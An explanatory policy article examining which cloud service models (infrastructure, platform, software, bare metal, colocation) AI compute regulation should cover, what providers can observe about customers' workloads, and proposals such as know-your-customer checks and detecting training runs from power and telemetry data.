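# Infrastructure, platform and software services in AI governance: which cloud providers should compute rules cover?

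## Cloud service categories and how AI uses computing power

Cloud computing is the sale of computing power over a network. A provider runs the machines in a data centre and charges customers for what they use. AI companies are among the largest customers, because the specialised chips that train and run AI models cost more than most developers can pay up front. Providers sell access to these chips in several forms, which differ widely in how much freedom they give the customer. Any law on AI computing power has to specify which forms it covers.

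Suppose a data centre holds 1,000 AI chips. One company rents all of them for three months and uses its own software and data to train a model. Another company sends questions to a finished model running on the same chips. Both are buying computing power, but the renter can build whatever its engineers know how to build, including a model that nobody outside the company has seen, while the other company gets only what the finished model will produce. Lawmakers who want providers to identify customers or report large training runs clearly have the renter in mind. It is harder to say whether the rules should also cover the other company, and many commercial services fall between the two.

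A thousand chips is a small order by the industry's standards. Nvidia's H100 chip launched in 2022 at $34,000, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the non-profit institute Epoch AI. At that price, a thousand would have cost $34 million. The largest developers use more than a thousand times as many. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic about 1.2 million, according to median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Both companies own very little of that hardware and rent from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle, CoreWeave and others.

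### The three service models

The usual terms for these forms of sale come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards body. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011, Special Publication 800-145) sorts cloud services into three "service models" according to what the customer can run and configure.

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is rented processing, storage and networking on which the customer can run "arbitrary software". The customer controls the operating system, storage and applications, and may have some control over networking components such as firewalls. For example, a company that rents 1,000 chips to train its own model is buying IaaS.

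With platform as a service (PaaS), the provider, rather than the customer, manages the operating system and the infrastructure beneath it. The customer supplies its own application, written with programming languages and tools that the provider supports, and may be able to adjust the environment that hosts it. A developer who uploads training code to a managed service, and never logs in to the machine that runs it, is using something like PaaS.

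Software as a service (SaaS) is a finished application that the provider runs. The customer uses it through a browser or another program and can change, at most, a few settings. Mell and Grance give web-based email as their example, and a chatbot also fits the description. A company that sends questions to a finished model is using SaaS too, even if its own software sends them through an API, an interface through which one program passes requests to another and receives results. NIST's later guide to applying the definition, *Evaluation of Cloud Computing Services Based on NIST SP 800-145* (Simmon, 2018), treats an API as an ordinary way to reach a SaaS application. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a paper on what providers of computing power could do for AI regulation, also classifies access to pre-configured AI models as SaaS.

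An IaaS customer controls the software that runs on the provider's servers but cannot open a server or swap a chip. NIST's definitions of IaaS, PaaS and SaaS all contain nearly the same clause, under which the customer does not manage or control the underlying cloud infrastructure. A footnote explains that this infrastructure has a physical layer of servers, storage and network equipment, and above it a layer of software that lets the provider share out the equipment. Saying that an IaaS customer has "control over hardware" is mostly harmless shorthand, but it can mislead when a rule distinguishes between possessing a chip and merely using it.

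### Virtual machines, bare metal and colocation

Infrastructure services differ in how much of the server's software the provider controls. Providers typically divide a server into virtual machines, each with its own operating system and its own isolated code and data. A layer of the provider's software, the hypervisor, sits between the customer and the physical machine. In a bare-metal service, as Heim and colleagues explain, the provider omits that layer and gives the customer a whole server, and the customer becomes responsible for all the software on it. This makes bare metal the least supervised form of IaaS, although the customer does not own or physically possess the server, and the provider still controls the network that connects it to everything else.

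Large AI jobs already run mostly on dedicated, single-tenant machines, which may not meet all of NIST's criteria for cloud computing. Under the NIST definition, written by Mell and Grance, customers can order capacity without dealing with the provider's staff and reach it over a network by standard means. The service also draws on a pool that serves many customers, grows and shrinks quickly with demand, and meters use. A developer that negotiates a multi-year contract for tens of thousands of dedicated servers may get few of these features. Simmon relaxes the pooling test, so a service passes if it *could* serve several tenants, even if it has only one. A long exclusive lease might still fail on self-service and quick scaling. The biggest purchases of AI computing power could therefore fall outside the strict definition of cloud computing, even though they are clearly rented infrastructure.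 Heim and colleagues prefer the term "compute provider" to "cloud provider" because they associate "cloud" with a particular business model and also want to include companies such as Meta that supply computing power mainly to themselves.

Colocation is one level below IaaS. The customer buys its own servers and chips and rents space, power, cooling and a network connection for them. The colocation provider supplies no computing power, and the customer, unlike an IaaS customer, controls the hardware. NIST has no category for colocation. The closest is the "private cloud", which is infrastructure for the exclusive use of one organisation. That organisation may own the infrastructure even when it is housed on someone else's premises. On its face, a rule for sellers of IaaS would not cover the colocation provider, though a rule about the possession or sale of chips would apply to the customer.

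### Weights, training, fine-tuning and inference

A current AI model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them. The largest models have on the order of a trillion weights. Developers now commonly use 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, according to Epoch AI. At 8 bits each, a trillion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on an ordinary external drive. Anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. A company can sell access to a finished model without handing over a copy by keeping the weights on machines it owns or rents and sending customers only the results.

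Computing work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. The size of a job is its total FLOP, while the speed of a chip is measured in FLOP *per second*. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, from a project that models the pace of AI progress, estimates that the standard AI chip of 2024 can perform about 10¹⁵ (a million billion) FLOP per second. The 1,000 rented chips could together reach 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. Chips run well below their top speed on real jobs, so the times that follow are minimums.

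Training creates the model. Chips process enormous quantities of text or images through it, measure the error in its predictions, and repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce that error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest current estimate of training compute, at about 940 septillion operations, or 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as Our World in Data reports from Epoch AI's database. The 1,000 rented chips would need 30 years to perform that many operations. Such figures are often rough. Where developers do not publish a total, Epoch AI estimates it from the model's design and data or from the hardware and running time. According to Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, even estimates labeled "confident" may be off by a factor of three in either direction, and "speculative" ones by a factor of 31. About half of the notable models, including many of the newest, have no figure,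 which makes it harder to apply any rule triggered by training compute.

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further, usually on a smaller and more specific set of examples. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each word of data. Fine-tuning a trillion-weight model on 100 million words of company documents would then take 6 × 10²⁰ FLOP, which is ten minutes' work for the 1,000 chips and less than a millionth of GPT-6 Astra's total. Most customers' fine-tuning takes little computing power, but developers' refinement of their own models can take far more. Such refinement was once a small part of the computing that went into a new model. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes how OpenAI scaled it up to produce GPT-5.

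Inference is running a finished model to get an output. Each word of an answer takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition, so a 500-word answer from a trillion-weight model takes around 10¹⁵ FLOP, or one second of one chip's time. (Many models use only some of their weights for each word, which reduces the computation.) It would take a little under a trillion such answers to match the training of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has around a billion users, so they would reach that total with fewer than a thousand answers each. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for inference and half for research and training. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged that inference already took the larger share across the industry as a whole.

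### Why governments regulate computing power

Sastry and colleagues argue for regulating chips because they are physical objects, whereas data, algorithms and trained weights are easy to copy and hard to track. A large AI data centre is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, but nobody can withhold an idea already in circulation. Officials can count chips and the operations they perform. Few companies make them. TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands builds. Ownership is also concentrated. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

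Control over computing power is incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025, despite US export controls. Its middle estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total. Training compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do, as Sastry and colleagues concede, and better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations. Governments have still used it because it gives them a number to write into a rule. A US executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to notify the government of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. No publicly known model had reached that threshold when Sastry and colleagues wrote in February 2024, but the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra is more than nine times that threshold.

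Controls on chip sales leave a gap because a customer that cannot buy chips may still be able to rent them. Closing it means placing duties on the providers that rent them out, and the service categories named in the rule then determine which providers are covered. A rule for IaaS alone would cover the provider of the company training on 1,000 chips but not the provider of the company asking questions. A rule for "cloud services" in general would cover both, along with every seller of web-based email. Heim and colleagues include any service that gives customers access to hardware with enough flexibility to define their own use, which covers some PaaS, and they exclude access to pre-configured models. They also focus on customers whose use passes a threshold relevant to the most advanced AI, so a small firm renting a few chips would not come under scrutiny. The choice of which services to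 cover has financial consequences for sellers, even more so since November 2026, when a US export rule took effect that requires licences for advanced chips in data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies.

NIST's categories were written for broad comparisons of cloud services, not to draw such a line. Mell and Grance addressed system planners, programme managers and technologists who were buying or selling cloud services, and described their scheme as a simple taxonomy "not intended to prescribe or constrain" how anyone does business. Simmon warns that deciding whether something counts as a cloud service is "not always definitive". Several of his tests have a subjective version, in which customers judge by their own requirements, so two customers may reach different answers about the same product. Whether a product is PaaS or an extensible form of SaaS depends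 partly on whether its main customers are developers or end users. That imprecision is acceptable when a government office is choosing an email system, but it is a poor basis for penalties. The customer-identification rule that the US Commerce Department proposed in January 2024 has its own legal definition of an infrastructure product.

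## What the customer controls and what the provider can see

A rule for cloud providers has to cover the customers who could do what worries lawmakers, and it has to require only information that providers are in a position to know. The NIST categories are a poor guide to both because each combines several kinds of control and none describes what the provider can observe.

### Seven powers

A customer that buys access to computing power for AI may hold any of seven powers:

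- choosing the operating system, the base software on which everything else on the machine runs
- running arbitrary code
- linking many chips into one job, which every large training run requires
- supplying the training data
- changing a model's weights
- taking the weights away, as a file to run elsewhere
- setting the limits on outputs, such as which requests the model refuses

The table shows the usual position under five arrangements, though products vary, especially in the middle columns. In managed training, the customer uploads its own training code, and the provider runs that code on machines it administers. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples, and the provider uses them to adjust a model it supplies.

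| Power | Bare metal | Virtual machines | Managed training | Hosted fine-tuning | Ready-made model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the operating system | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Run arbitrary code | Yes | Yes | Yes, within the provider's environment | No | No |
| Link many chips into one job | Yes, over the provider's network | Yes, over the provider's network | Yes, up to the service's limits | No | No |
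| Supply training data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, in a set format | No |
| Change the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only by the provider's method | No |
| Take the weights away | Yes | Yes | Usually | Rarely, unless the original weights are public | No |
| Set limits on outputs | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | Only through settings |

Customers lose little control when they move from bare metal to managed training. They give up the operating system, but they can still train a large model from scratch and take the weights with them. A rule that exempted every service with a provider-run operating system would therefore exempt services that customers can use to train large models. Customers lose much more control with hosted fine-tuning, where they no longer write the program that runs on the chips.

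Of the things a customer might do, copying the weights to its own machines matters most for enforcement, because the provider cannot undo it. A provider can stop a training run by closing the customer's account, but if the weights have already been copied, the customer can keep running the model. A customer that has the weights and can retrain the model freely also controls the limits on its outputs, since it can change what the model refuses to do.

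Even on bare metal, the provider has partial control over how chips are linked, because it runs the network. The network's layout shows which machines could be working on the same job, although this is weaker evidence than it used to be. *INTELLECT-1*, a model trained over the internet, needed its machines to synchronise only once every 38 minutes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025).

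### What providers can observe

To work out what providers know, Heim and colleagues held six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and read the privacy policies of Amazon, Google, Microsoft, CoreWeave and others.

Every provider has its customers' names, billing addresses, card or bank details, and the times and internet addresses of their logins. A determined customer can falsify much of this. The provider also knows how many chips a customer has, what type they are and how long the customer has had them. It bills on those figures, and the customer can hardly alter them. Providers monitor power draw and network traffic to keep their machines working properly, and they meter the data that enters and leaves a cluster. Some also collect readings from inside each server, such as how busy the chips' cores and memory are. That is difficult on bare metal,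 where the provider runs no hypervisor.

Customer content means code, training data and weights on rented machines, and prompts and outputs for a ready-made model. Heim and colleagues found that infrastructure services are typically designed so that the provider cannot keep or inspect customers' code and data. The providers' terms allow access only with permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law requires it. *Privacy in Responsible AI* (2025), a comparison of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, reports that all three disclose customer content only when legally required, and first try to notify the customer or redirect the request.

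When the US Commerce Department proposed that providers report foreign customers' large training runs, industry groups said that providers can see little of what their customers do. CCIA's *IaaS Multi Association Letter* (2024), from a group of trade associations, objected that infrastructure providers do not readily have access to information such as customers' training or cybersecurity practices. The US-China Business Council (USCBC) went further and told the department that providers generally cannot see customers' workloads, for privacy and security reasons.

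The trade groups are right that a provider that rents out machines can't see the content of its customers' work. It doesn't know how a customer cleaned its data or secured its weights, so if it has to report those details, it will leave the form blank or copy whatever the customer declares. But "no visibility into workloads" is too strong if it includes the size of a job, because the provider bills for that. BSA, a software-industry association, suggested requiring reports only when a foreign customer gets access to a very large, defined amount of computing power, such as 10²⁶ operations. This is more workable because a provider can check the amount against its own records.

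### Four roles for compute providers

Heim and colleagues also consider what providers could do for AI regulation with the access they have. They propose four roles for providers and judge some far more feasible than others.

As securers, providers protect models, data and other trade secrets with guards, locked premises, up-to-date firmware and network defences. A customer that also follows good security practice is probably safe from opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not from state-backed hackers. The paper calls for stronger security standards for providers that can host the most advanced training.

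Record-keeping is the easiest role, since providers already collect most of the data for billing and maintenance. The records could show governments national trends in AI computing, link heavy use to real legal entities, and help investigators identify who built or ran a system that caused harm. In many cases the provider would keep the records and hand them over only in response to a warrant or a suspected violation. Providers would report proactively only in exceptional cases, such as very large training runs.

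Verifying means actively checking what customers say. Heim and colleagues divide it into four tasks:

- Identity verification establishes who the customer is, and they think it likely to be feasible if the process is rigorous and concentrates on the largest customers.
- Workload classification establishes what kind of job is running, for instance training or inference. They rate this as likely feasible for very large jobs.
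- Compute accounting estimates how many operations a job has used, which they consider feasible by several methods.
- Detailed verification would confirm particulars, such as whether a customer trained on a certain dataset. Providers cannot currently do this without reading the customer's code or data.

They sketch a procedure that combines these tasks. The provider first lists the few hardware set-ups it sells that could train a frontier model efficiently, and gathers sample measurements of known jobs on each. It then asks any customer using such a set-up to prove its identity and declare what the hardware is for. The provider checks the declaration using automated classification, and staff follow up where the result is unclear.

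Cloud providers would enforce compute rules by withholding computing power. They can already suspend an account, and they could refuse a very large job until the developer shows that it has notified the government. Blocking a particular model on a customer's rented machines is much harder, because the provider would have to know which model is running.

The scheme assumes that the provider and the customer have separate interests, but often they do not. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and other leading developers have close financial ties to the companies that rent them chips. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that such pairs have strong incentives to collude on false reports, and they propose whistleblower schemes, outside inspection and possibly licences for the providers themselves. This limitation is serious because the largest training runs are the most likely to involve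 such a pair.

### Counting operations

Compute accounting needs only four numbers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which proposes audits of how much computing each cloud customer receives, takes the formula from Heim and colleagues:

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × active seconds × number of chips

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that the job achieves. The provider knows the other three numbers from its billing system. It can either assume a typical utilisation, which gives what Heim and colleagues call a theoretical compute budget, or measure how busy the chips were, which gives an empirical one. Both are upper limits for any single job, because the same total could come from one large training run or a hundred small experiments.

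The provider would add up each customer's jobs and check the sum against the chip-hours it had billed. One provider's total leaves out any computing the customer buys elsewhere, so *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* says that audits would probably need a platform where providers share information. Heim and colleagues want providers to record the rate of use as well as the total, since a high rate can reveal a large project even when the provider hosts only part of it.

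### Telling training from inference

Most of the rules in question apply to training, so a count of operations is of limited use without knowing what they were for. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected large training runs to stand out because they would use tens of thousands of chips at fairly constant load, with regular traffic patterns between servers and little traffic to the internet. The evidence was thin at the time. Classifiers had told ten model designs apart with 95% accuracy in a public dataset of more than 3,000 jobs, but the researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few hardware set-ups. Heim and colleagues warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

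Three studies from 2026 tested the idea directly, all relying on the same physical facts. Training does about three times as much computation per word as inference, and it pauses regularly to update the weights. When many chips train together, they do this in step, so their power use rises and falls together. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites earlier measurements in cloud data centres where these joint peaks left about 3% of power capacity spare during training, compared with about 21% during inference.

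Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, detected training from readings that chips already produce, including power, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They made 1,404 recordings on nine chip models, from a laptop part to current data-centre hardware. Their classifier separated training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy. It wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training cases, so a provider with 10,000 non-training jobs would get about 300 false alarms. The provider could reduce that number by raising the alarm threshold or by classifying only very large jobs.

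The researchers also disguised training as other work, alternately improving the disguises and the classifier over five rounds. Accuracy on unfamiliar disguises fell to between 43% and 87% in the hardest cases, where the person hiding the training knew the classifier's inner workings. Jobs spread over several chips, up to eight, were much easier to catch, with accuracy of at least 99.6%. These results hold only if the readings have not been falsified. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the host operating system, the hypervisor or the hardware. Managed training fits that assumption. On bare metal, the customer runs the operating system, so the provider would need a protected way to read the chips.

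A probe outside the chip avoids the problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current sensor around the power cables of a single H200 and sampled the current ten million times a second. From 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, they could tell training, inference and other computing apart with 97% accuracy, including for models the classifier was not trained on. The chip's weight updates were especially distinctive. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained only on the other three. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises and 48% to 88% for the fourth, which rose to at least 98% when they added a special rule. Their method needs physical access to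 every chip it monitors, and they have shown it on only one.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for training using a single power meter for a whole facility. Large training runs repeat a cycle of computation and communication about once a second, and a meter that samples at least twice a second can detect this cycle. Their method detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute windows, with false alarms in 1% of windows. That means about three false alarms a day, so for longer observation they combined the evidence from many windows and aimed for one false alarm per thousand day-long runs. At that setting, the best disguise they found escaped detection for a full day in 13% of cases. In a small training experiment, this disguise increased the computing needed for the same result by 93%.

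These figures come from simulated power data, and the researchers have not checked their own simulation of inference against real measurements. The method detects a rhythm in power use rather than training itself. Large batches of routine inference may have a similar rhythm, and equipment that smooths a data centre's power demand to help the grid could hide the rhythm of training. Detection is also harder in a cloud facility with many tenants than in the case Kimpson and colleagues modelled, where a single job takes 90% of the AI power and the operator has declared it to be inference.

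A cloud provider can therefore expect to recognise a large, ordinary, undisguised training run. Disguise makes recognition less reliable, but the methods researchers have tried usually use a good deal of extra computing. The more fundamental difficulty is that training has changed. In reinforcement learning, now a standard stage in building reasoning models, the model generates many attempts at a problem and training then favours the successful ones. Generating the attempts is inference, and it runs on the same software that companies use to serve customers. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) found that it took 49% of the time per training step in one test and 58% in another with longer answers. *History Rhymes* (2025) measured 84% for a coding model and 91% for a mathematics model.

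In a reinforcement learning run, a chip may spend most of its time on work that looks like answering questions. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded only conventional fine-tuning, and Kimpson and colleagues modelled only training that proceeds in regular steps, so their accuracy figures are weak evidence about reinforcement learning. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the line between training and inference may stop being a reliable boundary for regulation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rejects a simpler test, which is to look for the higher-precision numbers sometimes expected in training, because developers have also trained large models at low precision.

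### Does less control mean more visibility?

The less the customer controls, the more of its work generally passes through the provider's own software, so it seems natural that the provider should see more. A company that rents out bare servers has none of its own software on them. A managed training service stores the customer's code and data, a fine-tuning service must process every example, and a company that answers prompts must read them in some form to answer them.

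The division into infrastructure, platform and software services is a less reliable guide to what the provider knows than to what the customer controls. Content on a provider's disks may be off limits to its staff, and many customers of managed services insist on that. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) groups platform customers who have highly confidential workloads with customers who rent hardware, and says that monitoring either group's content might require advances in confidential computing.

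Confidential computing uses processor features to isolate a virtual machine from the computer that hosts it. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that this protects code and data in use from potential intruders, including the hypervisor and the provider's own administrators. A provider could otherwise measure operations directly with the chip's performance counters, but according to NVIDIA's documentation for the H100, these are off in this mode because an attacker could use them to infer what is running. Monitoring traffic between chips may not help either, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that the data could be encrypted.

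A company can also put a ready-made model inside a sealed virtual machine. The person sending prompts then controls almost nothing and the hardware owner can see almost none of the content, contrary to the simple rule. The hardware owner still knows who is paying, for how many chips and for how long.

The same technology might eventually give regulators more information. A sealed machine can produce a signed statement about what it is running, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how customers could use this to prove specific facts about a job without revealing their code or data. In 2024, Heim and colleagues also hoped developers could use such methods to prove, for example, that they had run a certain safety test, but cautioned that nobody had fully validated the methods in commercial use. One mode in NVIDIA's operations guide also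 limits a sealed virtual machine to one graphics chip, which rules out large training runs in that mode.

Under a zero-retention contract, the company that runs a ready-made model agrees not to store prompts and outputs once it has returned the answer. Its machines still process the text in readable form, so an automatic filter could act on a request as it arrives, depending on the contract. The provider could therefore still comply with a duty to block certain requests, but it would have only billing records to use if it had to investigate past use.

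How much of a customer's content a provider can see depends at least as much on encryption and contracts as on the type of service. But under any of the five arrangements, whoever runs the chips can report how many it supplied and for how long, so quantity is a safer basis for a legal duty than content.

### The same job under five arrangements

Suppose a customer uses 1,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 2.16 million chip-hours. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives nearly the same figure, 2.1 million H100-hours, for training the larger model, whose weights anyone can download. The customer's chips would perform about 7.8 × 10²⁴ operations at full speed, or about 2.6 × 10²⁴ at 34% utilisation, the rate Heim and colleagues use in one of their examples. The lower figure is less than 3% of 10²⁶, so a reporting rule with that threshold would not apply, even though the job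 could produce a capable model.

By the end of a bare-metal rental, the provider would know who had paid, which chips they had used and for how long. Its network equipment would show that the servers had exchanged data heavily with one another, and its power meters might show the regular fluctuations typical of training. Together with the size of the order, this would justify a confident guess that the customer had trained a model. The network equipment might also record a large file leaving the cluster on the last day. A model with 120 billion weights takes up 120 gigabytes at 8 bits per weight, but many other files could be that size, so the size alone would not identify the file as the model. The provider would not know what data the customer had used for training, what the model can do or where it is now.

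With virtual machines, the provider would have the same records and probably better technical readings, since its hypervisor runs on every server. It would therefore be more confident in its guess about training. If the customer had switched on confidential computing, though, the provider would know only about as much as it did on bare metal.

Managed training spares the provider most of the guesswork about a job, because the customer submits it to a training service. The provider's logs would show when the run started, how often it failed and restarted, and when it saved copies of the weights. The code, the data and the finished model might all be stored in the customer's account on the provider's machines. An investigator with a court order could learn a great deal from them, but the provider's staff would not ordinarily open them.

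Hosted fine-tuning on this scale would be very unusual. At 34% utilisation, 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations are enough to fine-tune a trillion-weight model on about 440 billion words, whereas a company's own documents might total 100 million words. The provider would notice the size of the upload before the job began. By the end, it would have handled every training example and would know which model it had changed and how. It would normally still hold the resulting weights and could test or delete them.

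A customer of a ready-made model would pay for the text going in and out rather than order chips. Keeping 1,000 chips busy for 90 days would take something like 2.6 billion 500-word answers from a trillion-weight model. The model company would know the account, the volume and the model version, and it would have the prompts and outputs unless it had agreed not to keep them. It might know little about the people behind the prompts if the customer was running an app with millions of users. If the model company rents its chips, the owner of the data centre would know even less, because its records would show that the model company was using 1,000 chips but would not identify the customer.

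## The argument for regulating infrastructure providers

A government that wants to know who is training powerful AI models can ask the developers, or it can ask the companies that rent out the chips. Those companies already record who used how much. The usual argument for putting legal duties on them, and not on sellers of finished software, has four premises:

1. The most capable models need very large amounts of computing power.
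2. Many developers rent that power.
3. Only a customer that can run its own code can turn rented computing power into a new model.
4. The providers that can supply enough of it are few and easy to identify.

If all four premises are true, a government can reach most of the companies able to build a frontier model by regulating a small number of providers, without imposing new rules on sellers of web-based email. Researchers made most of this argument in 2023 and 2024, and some of the premises have held up better than others since then.

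### Why start with computing power

Sastry and colleagues see advantages in regulating chips because computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable. They calculate that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting storage and cooling, so large clusters can be detected by their electricity use. Developers' fleets have since grown much larger, and OpenAI's had reached 1.9 gigawatts by the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the demand of 1.5 million American homes. An owner could still put a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. A government also needs information from the owner to find out what the chips are computing, because satellite photographs don't show it.

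Computing power is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can cut off its power supply or network connection. Published ideas are harder to restrict. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Computing power is also quantifiable, whereas officials have no good measure of a research team's talent.

Renting out chips makes it even easier to exclude users, because a provider can cut off a customer at any time, while a seller can't recall a chip once it has gone abroad.

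All three properties belong to the hardware, though, so they apply equally to the chips behind a chatbot. A company that answers prompts can also meter its customers and refuse them service. The reason to cover only infrastructure providers must be that only customers who run their own code can create a model, which matters only if the rule is meant to regulate model creation.

Sastry and colleagues give two reasons for regulating development as well as use. First, someone with a copy of the weights, perhaps a stolen one, can run the model on a few chips that regulators are unlikely to find. Second, a small deployment can do great harm, for example if a model designs a new pathogen and the user shares the design online.

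### Egan and Heim's know-your-customer scheme

Banks have to establish who their customers are and who owns them. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed a similar duty for companies that supply computing power. At the time, US cloud providers did not have to verify a customer's identity before renting out advanced AI chips, even to Chinese companies that could not buy them.

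Egan and Heim define a compute provider as an entity, usually a cloud company, that gives access to computing power and infrastructure. They would leave room to include hardware suppliers and developers with their own data centres, though they expect this would need new legal authority.

The scheme applies above a threshold of total operations. Egan and Heim suggest starting at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, the leading models of 2023. Sastry and colleagues put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Only a handful of models had used that much. Egan and Heim cite an estimated cost of $50 million for GPT-4, so any company above the threshold could afford the paperwork. Government and industry would review the threshold regularly. They might lower it if better algorithms made smaller training runs dangerous, or raise it if society got better at managing the risks.

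The provider would convert each customer's chip-hours into FLOP and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing the checks would lose access. Most would complete them before starting, because orders for thousands of chips normally go through a sales team. Egan and Heim expect few borderline cases, since most customers use far less than the threshold and frontier developers use far more. They also note that a developer's total use may be two to four times what the final training run needs, because developers also use compute for trials and refinement.

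From customers above the threshold, the provider would collect:

- the company's name, legal form, proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number
- the names of its directors, board members and senior managers
- the name, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number of key personnel and of each beneficial owner, meaning anyone who has substantial control of the company or owns at least 25% of it
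- a broad description of what the computing power is for, and where relevant the details of anyone to whom the customer sublets it

The provider would check these details against government registries and keep records of what it supplied or refused. It would also watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as when a customer appears to be training a model after saying it was only running a finished one.

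Providers would report customers that matched a "high-risk" profile set by the government. Signs might include being on a US sanctions list, strong ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, or a request for much more computing power than current leading models need. The government could then order a provider to pause or stop the service. Egan and Heim also wanted the Commerce Department to require a licence for renting computing power above the threshold to organisations on its Entity List, which names foreign bodies subject to export restrictions. They opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers because it would take business from US providers and encourage China to rely on its own technology.

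They cite banking as a warning about enforcement. US regulators did not enforce reporting requirements between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985, reporting rose sharply.

The proposal has no explicit rule for platform or software services. Its definition appears to cover a managed training service once a customer's use passes the threshold, because the service gives customers access to computing power. Both papers leave out services that offer finished models, though neither argues that these models are harmless. Egan and Heim exclude them by setting inference aside, but add that oversight of inference "might also be a future policy tool". Heim and colleagues say their methods could help if governments wanted to regulate those services too.

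### Do capable models still need so much computing power?

The best AI models need large training runs. GPT-6 Astra's estimated training compute is about 47 times that of GPT-4. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The company would be unlikely to spend this much if small training runs worked as well.

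Better algorithms keep reducing the operations needed for a given level of performance, and each dollar buys more operations every year. This is an objection to regulating infrastructure providers, but Sastry and colleagues reply that the richest developers use the same improvements to build even better models, so the most capable models continue to come from a few companies with very large numbers of chips.

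That reply works if the danger comes from the newest capabilities, which nobody has yet learned to defend against. It is much weaker if the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, because a model that can help someone make a biological weapon doesn't become safe when a better model comes out.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) finds that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed models by only about four months. People who download them never go through a provider's checks on training. But the developer of an open model needs a large training run, so a rule could still apply to the developer before release if the developer rented its chips from a covered provider.

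Better efficiency and growing budgets also make it hard to choose a threshold. Training a model of GPT-4's size takes about 19 million H100-hours at the 30% utilisation that Sastry and colleagues assume. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a rental price in the low $2s per hour for 2024, so the training run would cost about $40 million. Many companies far from the frontier could afford that. OpenAI's whole fleet at the end of 2025 could have trained the model in about 11 hours. If the threshold stays at GPT-4's level, the scheme will cover more and more ordinary businesses. If it rises with the frontier, the scheme will stop covering the kind of model that led Egan and Heim to propose it. Officials could revisit the threshold in regular reviews, but they would still face this trade-off.

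Some specialised models need little computing power. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took less than 10²³ FLOP to train, about a hundredth as much as models like GPT-4. The 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained on biological sequence data. A lower threshold for one risky field helps, but Sastry and colleagues concede that small, dangerous models will mostly need other kinds of regulation.

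### Who rents and who owns

Whether developers rent their chips depends on the developer. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for five of the largest.

| Developer | H100 equivalents in use, end of 2025 | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Rented from Amazon and Google, and since 2026 also from SpaceX and CoreWeave |
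| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Its parent company, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | Its parent company, SpaceX |

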